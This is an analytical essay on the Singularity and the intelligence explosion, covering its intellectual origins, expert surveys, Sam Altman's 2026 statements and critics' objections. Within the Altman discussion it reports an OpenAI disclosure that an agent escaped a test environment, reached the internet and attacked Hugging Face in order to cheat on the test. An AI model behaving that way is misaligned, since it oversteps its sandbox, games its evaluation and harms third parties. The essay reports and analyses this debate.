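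| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, up to the limits of physics | Good and Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems then take over the design work. Someone who trusts smooth curves expects computers to be four times as fast after four years. Someone who expects an explosion points out that the designers now run on the computers they design. If each doubling of speed halves the time to the next one, all the doublings together take

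2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

so computers reach their physical limits before the four years are over. (This assumes that nobody has to wait for a factory.) Someone who holds the strong version of the event horizon thinks that neither forecast is worth anything.

That last view goes too far. Yudkowsky illustrated why with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it will move, but a spectator who plays badly can still predict that it will win.

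None of the core claims requires a single machine mind. Yudkowsky's example of the feedback was people with brain-computer interfaces, who would probably use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces. The idea of a single mind in the popular picture must have come from somewhere else.

### Fiction, status and religion

Fiction is one likely source of these expectations. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, people hope that machines will give them power over their enemies, and fear that the machines will rise up against them. In 2020 Cave and Dihal added that films and stock photographs usually portray AI as a humanlike robot, and nearly always a white one. Stories need characters, and a humanlike robot with its own plan is easier to film than a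 company running thousands of copies of a program.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s, especially Vinge's, and call its continuing influence a scandal. But Good published the central argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, so the fiction explains that idea less well than it explains the image of a single mind.

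Cave gave another explanation in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020). He argued that powerful people had long used claims about intelligence to justify their rule, including the rule of men over women and of Europeans over the people they colonised. Anyone who has absorbed the idea that the most intelligent should rule will expect a more intelligent machine to take over. This may explain why people connect superintelligence with domination, but it has little bearing on whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Cave's paper as one of many works that dispute the concepts behind AGI.

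The scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared predictions by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both describe an unsatisfactory present, a sudden transformation, and a new world in which people have better bodies. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's promise that people alive after the Singularity will "live as long as we want", in a world without poverty or disease. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), the political scientist Lindsay parodies such hopes with the heading "The AGI Coming is Nigh!"

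Yudkowsky found the comparison with religion more annoying than the confusion of the three schools. He described people who read a blog post about a newspaper article, learn none of the three arguments, and dismiss the subject as "geek religion". In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Scientific American's interviewer similarly compares Yudkowsky's beliefs to a geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. The parallel with religion is real, but Kurzweil also made predictions about the price and power of computers by specific dates, which anyone can check.

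### Who gains from the prediction

In December 2025 James O'Sullivan, a digital humanities lecturer in Cork, offered a political explanation in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, and that the prediction serves their interests. Companies that say they are making humanity's last invention can justify enormous valuations without steady profits. When their leaders warn that it is dangerous, they present themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle it. Meanwhile, he says, governments write rules for hypothetical future systems and neglect the warehouse workers whom software already monitors and dismisses.

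O'Sullivan calls this process the "manufacture of inevitability". Since the mid-twentieth century, forecasters have promised human-level AI within about twenty years. He thinks twenty years is convenient because it is near enough to justify investment now and far enough to postpone accountability.

Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues made a related criticism in *How AI Fails Us* (2021) that applies more directly to the idea of a single mind. They argued that the dominant vision of AI treats intelligence as autonomous when it is really social, and that this vision tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. James Evans, one of the colleagues, later co-wrote the case for a collective intelligence explosion.

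Commercial interests probably explain why the prediction gets so much money and attention, but not where it came from, since neither Good nor Vinge had an AI company to promote. O'Sullivan's account also fits almost anything an executive might say, because promises and warnings both count as serving the company, so it helps little in deciding which of executives' statements are true. Near the end, O'Sullivan says his argument is about who gets to decide what people build, not about whether superintelligence will arrive.

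### Whether the origin of a belief counts against it

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A person might expect an intelligence explosion because of a film and still be right. Good's argument lacks a premise about how much each generation of machines improves on the last, and that gap would be just as serious if he had never read science fiction.

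Origins do matter when the only evidence is somebody's word. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a breakthrough is close. An executive would announce it with a probability of 80% if it were close, and 60% if it were not. After the announcement, the probability should be

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 25%.

The executive's motive for exaggerating has made the announcement nearly worthless as evidence, but it has not made the breakthrough any less likely.

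People can also have motives for doubting the Singularity. In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a separate species. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replied that their essay is popular mainly because people, herself included, want it to be true.

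Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found some direct evidence of social pressure on both sides when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. By their definition, an intelligence explosion eventually no longer needs people. Researchers at leading companies said their managers encouraged them to discuss the idea. Academics were more sceptical, and one said raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also noted that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to accept.

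The subject has since become more respectable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, was written by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the surveys found

Surveys collect many opinions at once, so one person's motives matter less. But the answers depend heavily on the wording.

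| Survey | Respondents | What machines must be able to do | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Part of a sample of 2,778 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 774 of the same sample | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
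| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts from a panel that began with 339 | Nearly all non-physical professional work, better than most professionals | Late 2050s |

The first row shows the surveys Bostrom used in his book, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their questions about when machines could do every task and every occupation gave dates 69 years apart, even though an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Opinions can also change quickly. According to AI Impacts, the date for occupations was 2164 in the survey a year earlier.

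The same survey asked some participants about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which a feedback loop leads to AI doing nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In the 2022 round, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct.

The newest figures come from a panel that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited from industry, universities and elsewhere (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. In the question, AGI meant a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost no more than five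 times as much as the professional.

The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Because that date applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives, the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% a few years later. Experts also gave an 11% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to the rise of humans. They thought an impact like electricity's was most likely, at 35%.

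These forecasts may be too slow. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. Test scores may rise faster than AI's usefulness at work, so this error does not show that the panel's AGI forecasts are wrong by the same amount. But the panel's latest answers also predate the proofs of late 2026. Other forecasters expect much faster change. The title of the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), puts the intelligence explosion in 2027.

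### Altman's announcements

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. Fortune (2025) explained that "takeoff" usually means the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and that Altman was not yet claiming fully automated self-improvement. Altman expected change to feel gradual as people got used to each new ability. He also predicted that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and the mathematical proofs of that year bear this out.

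On 25 July 2026 he went further, saying on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on the test. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk also wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances.

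Reporters had to define the Singularity themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as AI that surpasses humans, while Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, described it as technology that can improve itself. A machine could meet either definition without meeting the other.

By December Altman was placing the singularity later than he had before. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that on a podcast released on 6 December he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity". He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. He also wanted governments to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". In Yudkowsky's terms, Altman now hopes people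 will not cross the event horizon, though he said in 2025 that they already had.

Altman also doesn't seem to want the single mind that people commonly imagine. An October interview with him was titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026).

### The objections

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, answered the July statement within days in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They credit Vinge with a definition that requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and to improve itself repeatedly, too fast for people to predict or control. Vinge's own usage was broader, since it also covered people with better tools.

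Riemer and Peter argue that current systems fail on self-improvement because a model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, stay fixed while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, learned nothing from doing so. This is a good objection to the idea of a program rewriting its own mind, but Good's argument only requires a machine that designs a better successor. People can't rewire their own brains either, yet they have built machines that outperform them. Riemer and Peter accept that models generate training data and write code for later systems. Their better objection is that people still start and direct this work, although AI's share of it has been growing.

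On the other part of their definition, they say that asking whether people or machines are more intelligent "does not compute", because no single scale measures both. If so, they cannot also say that machines have failed to surpass people, since the comparison would be meaningless. They would do better to say that the Singularity, as they define it, is too vague for anyone to announce.

Riemer and Peter also warn of "anthropomorphic seduction". Because these systems talk like people, an attack caused by poor security can look like a mind waking up. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Singularity would require AI to escape control, set its own goals and sustain itself. The OpenAI models did break out, but they were pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the commentator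 Szczerba, who accepts that a gentler singularity may be under way but sees no sign of a runaway cycle beyond human control.

| Who | What the Singularity requires | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, July 2026 | No definition given; the change can begin while life seems normal | Yes |
| Altman, December 2026 | No definition given; he fears AI that people cannot understand or predict | Almost |
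| Riemer and Peter | Machines exceed human intelligence and keep improving themselves, too fast to control | No |
| Jackson | AI escapes control, sets its own goals and sustains itself | No |
| Szczerba | A runaway cycle beyond human control | No, except perhaps in a gentler sense |

Altman's July statement is compatible with most of these objections, because he did not say that people had lost control or that AI had goals of its own. If the Singularity is defined loosely enough for his statement to be true, the statement is much less dramatic. AI is progressing very fast, but that alone supports only the first of the three schools.

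### Fast machines and slow institutions

A person can expect very capable AI without expecting a Singularity. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast society changes.

Kapoor and colleagues want to take seriously both AI's potential and the obstacles between a capable machine and its effects, and they place the alternatives on a chart with those two axes. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Other people see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed.

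Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Even if AI designs drugs quickly, clinical trials will still take years. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a new trial a lung drug that it had created with generative AI. Sanders reports that the trial should enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe, a question that sceptics often leave out.

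Their position fits the fact that AI has increased the amount of code people write more than the number of products they release. But AI laboratories face fewer such obstacles, so an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies while most institutions changed little.

Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They had leading agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat such tests regularly with better models, so future results could prove them wrong.
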